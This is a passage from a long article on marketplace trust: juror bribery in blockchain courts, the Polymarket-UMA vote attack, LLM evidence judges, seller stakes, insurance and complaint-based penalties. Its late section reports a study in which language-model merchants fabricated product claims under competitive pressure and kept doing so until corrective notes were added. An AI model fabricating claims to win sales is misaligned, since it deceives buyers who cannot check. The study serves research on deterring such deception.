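Voting for the seller pays a juror more in both columns. (If the other two jurors split, the juror is in the majority either way.) Jurors who care only about money therefore all vote for the seller, so nobody is in the minority and the seller pays nothing. He only has to lock $16 in a smart contract to make his promise believable, because at most one of the three jurors can vote for him and lose.

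The attack fails if enough jurors vote honestly regardless of money. If two of three jurors do, the seller loses the case and pays $16 to the third. Larger panels raise his risk, since up to 15 jurors on a panel of 31 could claim the bribe, for a total of $240. Schuh's defence relies on these larger panels and on the attacker's own tokens, which would lose value once people saw that the court was corrupt. The threat to the tokens doesn't help much here, because a briber needn't own any. Larger panels help only if the victim appeals, which nobody would do over $15.

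Schuh suggests a future rule that would make it risky for jurors to prove how they voted. Anyone who learned a juror's vote before the votes were officially opened could report it, collect a reward and have the juror's stake slashed. A juror who sold his vote would then have to trust the briber not to report him.

### The Ukraine minerals vote

Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events, shows what can go wrong when token holders rather than jurors decide disputes. It settles its markets through a service called UMA. According to Fortune (2024), someone proposes a result, and anyone can challenge it within two hours by posting a bond. Holders of UMA's token then vote on the disputed result, with votes weighted by the number of tokens they hold.

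In March 2025, Polymarket ran a market of about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025) reports that the market's implied chance of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25, although Ukraine had not officially agreed to a deal. Someone had proposed "yes" too early, and when the proposal was challenged, UMA's voters upheld it. Polymarket conceded that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users" but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

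Accounts of who swung the vote differ. The most widely repeated figure comes from the journalist Colin Wu, whom ForkLog quoted as saying that one holder used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of the votes. But boorghani's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, which appears to be a copy of a CoinDesk report, attributes the result to a single account with about 1.3 million tokens and reports that nobody seemed to have made a large profit. The holder's motive is therefore unclear, though $9,000 of bets bought at 9 cents would have paid $100,000 once the result became "yes".

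UMA requires 65% of the votes for a decision, so the holder of a quarter of them needed other voters to choose "yes" too. Some may have misread the rules or held bets of their own. Others may have followed the large holder, since anyone who wants to be in the majority has a reason to vote with a block that size, which can give a voter with 25% far more influence than their share of the votes.

A randomly drawn jury would limit that influence. If each juror has one vote, someone with 25% of the stake controls a panel of 3 about 16% of the time and a panel of 31 about 0.1% of the time.

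No voting system can find the right answer to a dispute when the terms are too vague to determine one. In June 2026, a $345 million market on Polymarket was in dispute because traders could not agree whether an interim deal with Iran counted as the "permanent" peace in the rules (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Sales have the same problem when a listing promises "good condition". A marketplace can reduce such disputes by requiring sellers to state facts that a stranger could check, such as the length of a scratch.

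### Equal votes and limits on stakes

Schuh designed Accord, a court for the Solana blockchain, partly in response to such failures. As in Kleros, a juror's stake determines their chance of being drawn. Unlike in Kleros, an account can hold only one seat on a panel, and all jurors' votes count equally. Each application can also set up its own pool of jurors and choose the currency for stakes and the entry requirements, such as a professional licence.

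In Schuh's example, a client refuses to pay a freelance developer $2,000 held in a smart contract. Filing the dispute costs $20, of which $5 comes back if nobody appeals. Two of the three jurors vote for a refund, and they share the $15 in fees and the 200 units of stake that the third juror loses. The case takes about four days. Jurors' rewards and penalties depend on the final verdict, so a juror outvoted on the first panel can still win if a later panel agrees with him. This gives jurors a reason to consider what a larger panel would decide.

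Equal votes don't stop a rich attacker who splits his stake across many accounts. With 40% of the stake, he controls about 35% of 3-person panels and 13% of 31-person panels. With 60%, the figures are 65% and 87%, so appeals to larger panels help him once he has a majority. Kleros's last defence is to split its token in two, so that honest users can abandon the version the attacker controls. Accord has no such defence. Instead, Schuh advises applications not to file any dispute worth more than it would cost to buy a majority of the stake or bribe the jurors, whichever is cheaper.

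Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, turned a similar limit into a rule that a program can enforce before each vote. A market may go to a vote only if

committed stake ≥ possible gain from a false result ÷ share of votes needed to force it.

If traders could gain $1 million from a false result and 65% of the votes decide it, voters must commit at least $1.54 million. Any group large enough to force the false result then has at least $1 million to lose. Voters may use the same stake to back several markets, so the program also checks that they haven't promised too much. A voter with $1 million can't be the sole backer of two markets that need $600,000 each.

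Voters lose their stakes only if someone finds that they voted wrongly, and a corrupt majority won't rule against itself. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second tier of trusted reviewers. The market pays out immediately after the vote, but the voters' stakes stay locked while anyone can post a bond to appeal the result. If the reviewers uphold the appeal, the payouts stand, but the program slashes the stakes of those who voted wrongly and uses the money to compensate the victims.

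One paper compared its rule with UMA's record, using the total value of open bets as a proxy for the possible gain. Of 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets with usable data, 24 were too large for all the stake in UMA to have secured. The rule would have kept those 24 from going to an ordinary vote and could have sent them straight to the reviewers.

For the rest, Liu and colleagues estimated the reward needed to attract enough voters. If checking a result cost a voter $1 on average, $120 was enough for 99% of markets. The figure fell to $20 if AI tools cut the cost to 20 cents, and rose to $480 if each check took about 20 minutes of human work, costing $4. All three rewards are below the $750 bond that UMA typically takes from the loser of a challenge. For the $15 sale, however, paying a single voter for 20 minutes of work would take more than a quarter of the price.

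The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions: that everyone who checks learns the truth, and that the reviewers always identify false votes. The rule makes manipulation unprofitable but doesn't address honest mistakes. The model also assumes that voters check before they vote, although Caragiannis and Schwartzbach showed that getting them to do so is the main difficulty.

### A language model as judge

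Software may be cheap enough to judge small disputes if human jurors are too expensive. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a betting market in which traders submit evidence and a language model judges it. An outside event settles the bets in an ordinary market, but here the evidence can decide the outcome. For example, traders might bet on which of several AI models is best at a task and submit test questions as evidence.

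People who have placed bets have a reason to reject evidence against them, so payments for agreeing with one another would have to be very large to keep them honest. Hossain and colleagues therefore give the first decision to a language model, which accepts or rejects each piece of evidence and explains why. Traders then have a limited time to challenge it. Whoever offers the largest stake gets the right to challenge and must submit a written counter-argument, and the same model reads everything again. The challenger gets the stake back with a small reward from the market's fees if the model reverses its decision, and loses the stake otherwise.

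This resembles Schwartzbach's contract, except that the challenger bets against the judge's first answer rather than against another trader, and the odds are much worse. With a $10 stake and a $2 reward, a challenger with no money riding on the dispute can expect to profit only if the chance that the model will reverse itself is above 83%. The auction pushes stakes up, which makes challenges even harder to profit from. The rule should discourage frivolous challenges, but it also discourages people who are right and doubt that they can persuade the model. They lose their stake if the model repeats its mistake on the second reading.

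Hossain and colleagues concede that the model remains a central point of failure, although they expect errors to become rarer as models improve. But even a model that assessed evidence perfectly could decide a parcel dispute wrongly, because it receives only what the two traders upload, which may include faked photographs. It would also need evidence that neither trader controls, such as the weight the courier recorded at each end of the journey.

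## Seller stakes: when they deter and how they fail

A ruling against a seller achieves little if he has already spent the money and closed his account. Marketplaces can guard against this by requiring a stake, a standing bond that the seller posts before his first sale and that the marketplace can later take some or all of.

A seller gets each deposit back when the sale ends, so the money at risk rises and falls with the number of open orders. With a $15 deposit per order, ten open orders put $150 at risk and 200 put $3,000. A stake stays in place between sales and backs all of them at once, so it can cover a fraud discovered late, such as a counterfeit the buyer recognizes after a month. However, the stake doesn't grow with the number of orders.

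The idea behind seller stakes is older than online trade. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how to keep officials from taking bribes. One answer was to pay them enough that they would not want to risk dismissal, and to recover the cost by charging them an entrance fee. Officials would earn the fee back over time unless they were dismissed for corruption.

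### How large the stake must be

Let *G* be the most that a seller can gain by cheating before the marketplace stops him, and let *S* be his stake. The detection rate *d* is here the chance that the marketplace slashes the stake before he gets it back. If it does, he also loses his future business there, which is worth *V* to him today. Cheating costs him *d* × (*S* + *V*) on average, so the stake deters him if

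*S* > *G*/*d* − *V*.

This is the deterrence condition again, with *S* + *V* as the penalty *F*. (It leaves out mistakes. If the marketplace also slashes some honest sellers, *d* − *q* takes the place of *d*.)

Suppose a seller can take 20 orders of $15 a day for ten days, or $3,000 in total, before the marketplace upholds the first complaint. If shipping all the orders would cost $1,000, a seller who has the goods gains $1,000 more by keeping them than by shipping them. But a fraudster can list goods he never had, at a price that attracts more buyers than any honest seller would get. He gives up no honest profit, so he gains the full $3,000, and the stake has to be large enough to deter him.

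| Chance of losing the stake | Stake needed if he has no future business to lose | Stake needed if his future business is worth $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| 60% | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| 30% | $10,000 | $8,000 |

With 200 angry buyers, the chance should be close to 100%, unless the seller can withdraw the stake in time or has bribed the judges. The marketplace can also reduce *G* by handling complaints faster. If it upheld the first complaint after five days, the seller could steal only 100 orders, and the stake could be half as large.

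A seller who earns $200 a month and plans to continue indefinitely has future business worth $20,000 at 1% interest a month, so by the formula he needs no stake. Someone who is about to retire, or who can return under a new name, has little future business to lose and therefore almost nothing to deduct from the stake. The marketplace can't see who plans to leave, so it can safely count future business only for sellers it has reason to think will stay, and only if it can keep cheats from returning.

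### What it costs to lock money up

The formula leaves out what the stake costs honest sellers. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) include this cost in *Tempting the Agent*, which models sellers who can abandon a bad reputation and start again under a new identity. They meant the model for AI agents that sell services over a blockchain, but it applies to any seller who can change identities this way.

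A seller's record determines how many dollars of business customers entrust to him in each period. His stake is a fixed share of that business. If he is honest, he keeps a fee on each dollar. If he cheats, he takes most of the money but loses his stake and restarts with very little business.

A good record can make cheating more attractive, because it brings in more money to steal. Suppose a seller keeps 6 cents of each dollar he handles, could steal 70 cents of it, and values next month's dollar at 90 cents today. A steady dollar of monthly business is worth 60 cents to him if he stays honest, so he gains 10 cents by stealing, and that gain grows with his business. If the marketplace requires a stake of 30 cents per dollar, which costs him 3% a month to lock up, stealing yields 40 cents after he loses the stake and honesty yields 51 cents. More business then gives him more reason to stay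 honest. When Gatta and colleagues solved their full model with these values, a large enough stake eliminated cheating.

This works because capital is cheap in the example. A cheat loses an extra dollar of stake only once, but an honest seller bears the cost of locking it up every month he trades. Suppose he values next month's dollar at 95 cents. If locking up a dollar costs 2.5 cents a month, the lifetime value of honest trade falls by 50 cents, and the larger stake still makes cheating less tempting. If it costs 7.5 cents a month, that value falls by $1.50, and a seller with a lot of business finds cheating about 50 cents more tempting than before. The two effects balance at 5 cents a month, which is the rate at which he discounts next month's income.

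Gatta and colleagues nevertheless prove that a larger stake never turns an honest seller into a cheat. The reason is that the sellers whose temptation rises are the ones furthest from cheating. Suppose that capital costs 7.5 cents a month, honest sellers keep 10 cents of each dollar, and cheats can take 99 cents. The largest seller handles $100,000 a month, and a cheat who restarts handles $1,000. The paper's formulas then give these results:

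| | No stake | Stake of 50 cents per dollar handled |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers who gain by cheating | Those handling less than $18,600 a month | Those handling less than $12,250 a month |
| Largest seller's gain from staying honest | $82,000 | $67,000 |

The largest seller is more tempted to cheat than before, but would still lose $67,000 by doing so. The sellers near the borderline are small, and they are attracted by the chance to cheat repeatedly under new names. The stake cuts their profit from each repetition from $990 to $490.

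The proof covers the limiting case in which reputations barely change from one period to the next. In the numerical solutions, which allow faster change, larger stakes also generally shrank the set of sellers who cheat. The proof also requires honest trade to stay profitable after the cost of the stake. Our seller, who makes $10 on a $15 item, easily meets this condition. A reseller who keeps 5 cents of each dollar in sales and pays 6 cents to lock up his stake would lose money on every honest sale. Gatta and colleagues suspect that stakes this heavy could increase cheating, but they leave the case for later work.

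Large stakes may also make honest sellers less careful. In the model, better service improves a seller's record and brings more business, but more business requires a larger stake, so the seller gains less from improving. The paper proves that raising the stake never increases sellers' effort, and concludes that a marketplace should choose the smallest stake that deters cheating. The marketplace can also lower the cost to sellers by paying interest on their stakes.

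### Checking one job in ten

Stakes can make up for infrequent checks. *AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for sharing the revenue from AI-generated images among the people who contributed to them. To stop the companies that run the computations from skipping some of the work, it uses the stake formula above minus the payment for the job, which a provider also forfeits if it fails a check. If the marketplace held the buyer's $15 and checked one sale in ten, a seller who saves $5 by cheating would need a stake of 5/0.1 − 15 = $35, less the value of his future business.

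A simulation tested the rules on 100 providers over 500 rounds. In each round, a provider either did the work or cheated, mostly choosing whichever had paid better in its own experience.

| Rules | Share of providers honest at the end |
|---|---|
| No checks | 1.2% |
| Every job checked, cheats lose the stake | 98.8% |
| One job in ten checked, cheats lose the stake | 89.1% |
| One job in ten checked, cheats lose the stake and future income | 95.7% |

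At the end of the simulation, providers still acted at random about 2.4% of the time, and half of those random choices would be honest. The results for no checks and full checks are therefore about as extreme as the simulation allows. With a stake and a 10% check rate, the result was less extreme, probably because a provider that learns from experience can cheat many times before a check catches it. Adding reputation had the same effect as raising the check rate from 10% to about 14%.

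The simulation did not test 10% checks without a stake, so it can't show how much of the honesty came from the stake. The results do suggest that stakes must be large when checks are rare. With 10% checks, a stake of three times the payment was enough in only about 15% of simulated cases, while seven times was enough in about 96%. When the marketplace checked fewer than 5% of jobs, even fifteen times the payment was not reliably enough.

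A marketplace would have to check parcels through test purchases or courier records, because it can't rerun a delivery the way it can rerun a computation.

### Trading with less than full cover

A seller with valuable future business doesn't need a stake that covers every open order. Chen and Golab (2026), in *Credit Limits beyond Full Collateralization in Decentralized Micropayments*, work out when a smaller stake is safe. In their system, buyers run up small debts, settle them every four hours, and may owe more than they have staked. The same arithmetic applies to a seller who owes goods on orders that customers have already paid for.

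Default doesn't pay if future trade is worth at least as much to the seller as the part of his debt that the stake doesn't cover. Suppose the marketplace caps our seller's unfilled orders at $3,000 and he stakes $500. If honest trade earns him $200 a month, he stays honest as long as a dollar next month is worth at least 93 cents to him today. At 10% a year, not having to stake the other $2,500 is worth $250 a year to him.

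The result depends on four conditions. The marketplace must cap what anyone can owe, because no amount of future business outweighs an unlimited debt. It must have reliable evidence of who paid and who delivered. Continued access must be worth something. Defaulters must not be able to return at once with the same limit, so Chen and Golab suggest low initial limits that rise over time. They also exclude cases that depend on a buyer's unsupported word, so a parcel sale qualifies only if a courier or a dispute service can supply the evidence.

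Penalties don't rely on future business to deter merchants from cheating, because they make failing to deliver a loss within four hours. A test version of the system measured only the cost of recording payments, so there is no evidence yet of how real traders would behave under these rules.

### More to steal than to lose

A fixed bond that is large enough for a small shop can be far too small once the shop grows. In 2011, Taobao Mall, the part of Taobao where businesses sold to consumers, raised its compulsory deposit from 10,000 yuan (about $1,570) to as much as 150,000 yuan ($23,500). China Daily (2011) reported that Jack Ma, head of its parent company, Alibaba, said higher charges would help bring order after repeated complaints about fraud and counterfeits. At $15 an order, the old deposit covered about 105 unfilled orders and the new maximum about 1,570.

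A marketplace can limit each seller's open orders according to his bond, which is less crude than raising the bond for everyone. If a cheat is certain to lose his bond, $600 supports 40 open orders of $15. If the chance of losing it is 60%, it supports 24. The limit has to be in dollars, because a seller could otherwise build up an allowance on $15 items and use it to take orders for $500 phones. An honest seller will sometimes reach his limit in a busy season and have to add to his bond or turn customers away.

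### Sellers with nothing left to lose

A fine can't take more than a person has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. In his model, when people must pay for any accident they cause, those with very few assets take no care to avoid one, and people take more care as their assets grow.

A milder rule, under which people who took proper care owe nothing, can work better on poor defendants. Even someone whose assets fall somewhat short of the possible harm will then take proper care, because doing so removes the whole liability instead of only making it less likely. A marketplace can apply the same principle by letting sellers clear themselves with proof of tracked delivery.

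A stake deters small frauds because the marketplace already holds the money. But it no longer deters fraud once the seller is sure to lose the whole stake. A seller with a $3,000 stake who has already failed 200 customers loses nothing more by failing another hundred. The marketplace therefore has to stop new orders before the whole stake is committed, and let the seller resume only after he tops it up.

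The best evidence comes from oil drilling, where companies can go bankrupt and leave the public to plug their wells. According to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*, 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas in one year during the pandemic, and many abandoned wells followed. The state collects bonds in advance, but they were too small to pay for the cleanup.

Compulsory insurance has done better than ordinary bonds alone. A 2001 Texas law made drillers buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Premiums depended on their finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms then caused substantially less environmental damage and produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

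Insurance has to be compulsory because the people who most need it have the least reason to buy it. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses he could never have paid himself. Insurance also has to reward care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 who can reduce the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point. Without insurance, taking this care saves him $100 on average. With $500,000 of cover, it saves him $500 in premiums if the insurer can see how careful he is, but if the insurer can't, the cover makes him less careful. An insurer of online sellers would need their delivery and complaint records to set fair premiums.

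### Leaving before the complaints arrive

A stake does not deter fraud if the seller can withdraw it before buyers notice. Fraudulent sellers on Amazon exploited the same delay in detection around 2017. According to Marketplace Pulse's *Rise of Scam Amazon Marketplace Sellers*, Amazon paid sellers every two weeks and the fraudsters quoted delivery times of up to a month, so some collected the money and left before buyers realized that nothing was coming. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Got the Scam Sellers Issue Under Control* describes sellers with more than 6,000 negative reviews and reports that Amazon later made changes that improved the situation.

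The remedy is to hold the stake until every complaint about the seller's last order could have been decided. If delivery can take 30 days, buyers have 14 days to complain and an appeal takes 10 days, the marketplace should keep the stake for 54 days after the last sale. With a $3,000 stake and a 10% annual cost of capital, the wait costs an honest seller about $44. Shorter delivery promises reduce the wait, so a marketplace might let sellers choose between promising faster delivery and having their stake held longer. Chen and Golab also delay the release of merchants' stakes. Because their system settles every four hours, a merchant can steal at most four hours' worth of payments before the theft is detected.

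### One bond behind many promises

Suppose a seller pledges the same $3,000 stake to three marketplaces, and each allows him 200 open orders averaging $15. The stake covers his open orders on any one marketplace, but he can take $9,000 by defrauding buyers on all three and lose only $3,000.

Oil regulators create this weakness when they accept one bond for all of a company's wells. New Mexico's bond for drillers with 100 or more wells is $250,000, which, as E&E News points out, covers at most $2,500 per well. For a company with 1,000 wells, it covers $250 per well.

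A marketplace can avoid the problem by holding the stake itself and not letting the seller pledge it elsewhere. If several marketplaces want to share one stake, so that sellers have less money locked up, they need a common record of everything it backs. Liu and colleagues designed a check of this kind for voters who settle betting markets, which counts each dollar only once.

### Stakes that lose their value

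Some blockchain marketplaces and services require stakes in their own token. Suppose a seller has staked 3,000 tokens worth $1 each, and news of a large fraud on the site drives the price down to 20 cents. His stake is now worth $600, so the payments on 41 orders exceed the stake he would lose. If other sellers see the same opportunity, more frauds follow, the price falls further, and the remaining stakes deter even less.

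In May 2022, the token used for stakes on the Terra blockchain became almost worthless within days, as the dollar-linked currency that Terra supported lost its value. These stakes belonged to the computer operators who ran the network, not to sellers. The operators halted the chain because a controlling share of the stakes had become so cheap to buy.

Stakes in ordinary money or a well-backed dollar token avoid this spiral, but they cost sellers more to lock up. Gatta and colleagues instead suggest requiring tokens with few other uses, because honest sellers give up little by locking them away. Their model assumes that the stake keeps its value, so they don't weigh this saving against the risk of a collapse. Paying interest on dollar stakes addresses both that risk and the cost of locking up money. A marketplace that insists on its own token would have to demand more of it whenever the price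 fell, which would hurt honest sellers at the worst time.

### Penalties that hit honest sellers

Wrong rulings cost honest sellers more as stakes grow. Suppose one honest sale in 2,000 ends in a wrong ruling against the seller. If the marketplace takes the seller's whole $3,000 stake each time, honest sellers lose an average of $1.50 per sale, or 15% of their profit. A rival could also destroy the stake by buying a $15 item and filing a false complaint.

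Under Taobao Mall's 2011 rules, the site would take at least 10,000 yuan from a merchant who failed to honor an agreement, according to Marbridge Daily's *Taobao Mall Tightens Rules for Merchants* (2011). That is the profit on about 157 sales like the one in our example. Large marketplaces do make mistakes that hurt merchants, as Pinduoduo's payments to merchants for wrongful refunds show.

Smaller deductions fix most of this. If the marketplace takes $50 for each complaint it upholds, wrong rulings in one of every 2,000 sales cost honest sellers an average of 2.5 cents a sale. A seller tempted to save $5 on a single parcel is better off shipping it if the marketplace catches more than about one cheat in ten. A seller who cheats 200 customers loses the whole $3,000 stake after 60 upheld complaints. The marketplace can also freeze the money when a complaint arrives and take it only after the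 seller has had time to appeal.

### Honest sellers who can't afford the bond

A $3,000 stake costs a seller $25 a month if he could otherwise earn 10% a year on the money. If he makes 20 sales a month at a $10 profit each, the stake costs him $1.25 a sale. A seller who makes two sales a month loses $12.50 a sale, more than his profit, so he is better off leaving even if he has never cheated anyone. Other sellers don't have $3,000 to stake.

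Small merchants protested online when Taobao Mall raised its deposits. Alibaba responded by halving merchants' deposits for 2012, adding 1 billion yuan to its consumer protection fund and setting aside 500 million yuan to guarantee loans to small merchants, according to Marbridge Daily's *Taobao Mall Revises Rules in Response to Protests* (2011). China Daily reported that the site would pay the other half of each deposit. Buyers keep the same protection, but the deterrent is halved because a merchant who cheats loses only the half he paid.

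Shavell's 2005 paper explains why the best requirement is smaller than the largest possible harm. People whose assets fall just short of that harm already have almost the right incentives, so excluding them prevents little damage and loses all the benefits of their business. But it can be right to exclude those with the least to lose, because they cause the most harm. The Texas law seems to have excluded some of both groups. Boomhower found that some of the lost production was so expensive that it may have cost society more than it was worth.

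An insurer could post the bond for a poor seller. If one seller in 50 cheated each year and each fraud cost the insurer $3,000, it would have to charge each seller about $60 a year, well below the $300 that locking up the money costs. But a fraudster would also pay $60 to steal $3,000, so the insurer must be able to identify its customers and either turn them away or recover its losses from them.

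A marketplace can also let sellers start small. Suppose a newcomer with a $30 stake is allowed two open orders. If he adds his whole profit to the stake and finds enough buyers, he can have three open orders in the next round, then five, then eight. After ten rounds his stake covers 200 open orders, and he could never have stolen more than he stood to lose.

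## Platform penalties and the platform's own incentives

A marketplace that holds a seller's bond, or can expel him, still has to decide when to punish him, usually without knowing what happened, because it never saw what was in the parcel. It has only complaints, some from cheated buyers and some from people who misread the listing, ordered the wrong size or want a free item. On that evidence it can fine the seller, move his listings down the search results, suspend his account or hold back his payments.

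These penalties also affect the marketplace's own income. It earns the same commission on a fraudulent sale as on an honest one, and it may earn more from a fine than from the commission. Buyers and sellers therefore need some protection against the marketplace as well.

### Fees that depend on the rating

In 2003, Dellarocas proposed that the marketplace charge and reward sellers directly. *Money Talks?* (Li and Xiao, 2010) describes the proposal, in which the seller announces the quality he expects to deliver and pays a listing fee that depends on the announcement. After the sale, the seller receives a reward that depends on both the announcement and the buyer's rating.

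In a simplified version, suppose that 10% of parcels go wrong even if the seller ships, and that buyers rate truthfully. Suppose also that the second-highest bidder, who sets the price, would pay $15 for certain delivery and proportionately less for a smaller chance of it. The seller announces his chance of delivering. The marketplace charges him a fee equal to the amount his announcement adds to the price, and pays him $15 if the buyer's rating is positive.

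| Seller's choice | Price | Fee | Average reward | Shipping cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces 90% and ships | $13.50 | $13.50 | $13.50 | $5 | $8.50 |
| Announces 100% and ships | $15.00 | $15.00 | $13.50 | $5 | $8.50 |
| Announces 100% and ships nothing | $15.00 | $15.00 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The seller in effect collects money only from satisfied buyers, as he would under escrow, so he earns nothing by cheating. He also gains nothing by exaggerating, and a small extra payment based on the quadratic scoring rule would make reporting the true figure strictly best for him.

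Witkowski and colleagues criticize Dellarocas's scheme for requiring the marketplace to know the seller's costs and the distribution of buyers' valuations. If the marketplace wrongly believes that the second-highest bidder values the item at $10, and sets the fee and reward accordingly, each extra percentage point the seller announces brings him 15 cents and costs him 10 cents, so he announces 100%. The marketplace needs to know the seller's costs if it wants to keep rewards small. A $6 reward is worth $5.40 on average to a seller who ships, which is enough if shipping costs him $5 but not if it costs $7.

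Rewards also depend on satisfied buyers leaving ratings. In Li and Xiao's laboratory experiment, a higher cost of reporting discouraged buyers who had received the item from reporting, but had no significant effect on those who had been cheated. If half of satisfied buyers stay silent, the smallest reward that makes shipping worthwhile doubles from $5.56 to $11.11. *Effects of a reputation feedback system on an online consumer-to-consumer auction market* (Yang, Hu and Zhang, 2007) also supports penalties. In its computer simulation, punishing cheats improved the market more than rewarding honest sellers did, although the rewards and punishments were changes to a seller's score, not money.

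*The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003) describes how a marketplace can penalize dishonest sellers without fining them. The marketplace keeps past ratings private and tracks the gap between what each seller promised and what buyers reported. It then adjusts the seller's later descriptions before buyers see them. A seller who gained $3 by overstating one item would have later items understated until he had lost the $3. In the model, sellers always tell the truth if buyers are risk averse. But buyers have to trust the marketplace to alter descriptions only for this purpose.

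### A penalty that ignores ordinary complaints

A more recent design needs less information about costs and valuations. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, propose the Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty (CARP), a rule for claims that a marketplace can't check, such as "organic" or "clinically tested". The penalty depends only on the seller's current reputation and the share of their sales that draw complaints.

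Reputation, *r*, runs from 0 to 1. The seller sees it as a rating of up to five stars, and more stars bring more sales. In each round, *r* recovers a fixed fraction of its distance from 1, and the marketplace subtracts a penalty.

The simplest penalty would be proportional to the complaint rate *D*, but it has two faults. First, honest sellers also receive false complaints, so their reputation never fully recovers. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, the penalty is three times the complaint rate, and reputation recovers half of the lost ground each round, an honest seller settles at 3.5 stars. Second, buyers look less closely at what trusted sellers claim, so the same lie draws fewer complaints from a five-star seller's customers. His penalty is therefore smaller, even though he reaches more buyers.

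CARP's penalty is

*c* × (1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ).

The threshold τ is the highest complaint rate the marketplace allows without a penalty. The factor 1 + λ*r* makes the penalty for each complaint above the threshold larger for sellers with better reputations, and *c* sets the overall severity.

To choose τ, the marketplace estimates the false-complaint rate, *q*, and adds a margin. It can't observe *q* directly, but honest sellers' complaint rates should cluster around it, so it takes a figure near the bottom of the range for all sellers. In the simulations, *q* was 5% and the margin was half of that, so τ was 7.5%. The estimate is sound as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group. If most sellers exaggerate, their complaint rate starts to look normal, and the marketplace has to choose a figure lower in the range.

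The slope λ depends on how much more often misled buyers complain about unknown sellers than about trusted ones. If they complain 92% of the time about a seller with no reputation and 20% of the time about a five-star seller, λ is 92/20 − 1 = 3.6, the value Yang and colleagues used. The marketplace has to guess this ratio because it can't tell which buyers were misled. Yang and colleagues suggest that audits could supply it, but they leave this to later work. CARP therefore relies on an assumption about how buyers behave, though it needs no facts about any particular product.

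### How simulated merchants responded

Yang and colleagues tested CARP in a simulated market built from the real catalogs of 3,350 brands. Language models played the merchants and wrote the listings. Each merchant saw some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings, and could add claims of its own. A claim counted as fabricated if the full catalog record didn't support it.

They first checked whether telling the merchants to be honest would be enough. The four models still had fabrication rates of 63% to 80% when they were told to be honest but also pressured to beat rivals. Of six different wordings, only one made a large difference. It warned that false claims lead to complaints and penalties, and it worked on only two of the models, cutting their rates to 48% and 43% in one version of the test.

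The prompts that added competitive pressure contradicted the honesty instruction. One told the merchant that its only objective was to beat its competitors, and the other told it to ignore generic disclaimers. These figures therefore suggest that an honesty instruction can fail when the seller is also told to put winning above everything else, not that a model asked to be honest will usually lie. The models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

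Lying helped sellers attract buyers who could not check the claims. When the same four models acted as buyers and chose between an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, Gemma 3 picked the false one about 80% of the time and the other three did so at least 95% of the time.

The researchers then compared CARP with other penalties. Here is the share of sales that an honest merchant kept under each:

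| Penalty rule | Honest merchant's sales |
|---|---|
| CARP | 100% |
| Three established ways of scoring complaints over time | 96% each |
| Strong flat penalty, proportional to complaints | 91% |
| CARP without the forgiven threshold | 89% |

Honest merchants also keep all their sales when there is no penalty, so the figure matters only because CARP restrained dishonest merchants too. With all four models, CARP had the best combined result on misled buyers and lost honest sales. The threshold explains most of its advantage for honest merchants. An honest seller who would otherwise earn $10 on each sale loses an average of 90 cents per sale under the flat penalty and nothing under CARP.

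A penalty that lowers dishonest merchants' star ratings can protect buyers even if those merchants keep lying, because merchants with fewer stars sell less. Here, the penalty alone barely changed merchants' behavior. They knew that their sales depended on their stars, but nobody had told them that false claims lowered their ratings.

The merchants stopped fabricating for a while when the researchers added a short note to the prompt after each fall in reputation, but they started again once their ratings recovered. The note said that whatever the merchant had changed in its last listing was hurting it, and told it to reverse the change. A version of the note that stayed in the prompt had a lasting effect, lowering fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most and by 17 and 34 points in the others. A note of similar length about layout and wording, added at the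 same times, had almost no effect.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, which seems only partly right. The note never mentioned honesty and never appeared when lying cost the merchants nothing, so they were not simply obeying a rule against lying. But it did state the cause of the loss and what to do about it, which a self-interested seller would have to work out for himself. The experiment also doesn't settle who would supply the note. A marketplace doesn't write its merchants' prompts, though it could send the same message as a penalty notice.

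Stating the rule in advance was much less effective than the note. Merchants who read in every round that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales still fabricated about half of their added claims, compared with 6% to 31% for merchants who got the note. Human sellers may be better at guessing why their sales have dropped, but the result is evidence against secret penalties, such as a search ranking based on the hidden score that Nosko and Tadelis recommended to eBay.

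### Where the threshold fails

A seller who knows the threshold can lie just enough to stay below it. Let *d* be the probability that a misled buyer complains and *m* the margin, here one half. If he misleads a share *f* of his buyers, his complaint rate is *q* + (*d* − *q*) × *f*, so he reaches the threshold when

*f* = *mq* / (*d* − *q*).

The gap between true and false complaints, which sets the smallest penalty in the deterrence condition, also determines how much fraud a forgiving rule lets through. With *q* at 5%:

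| Chance that a misled buyer complains | Share of buyers he can mislead without penalty |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 7.5% | 100% |

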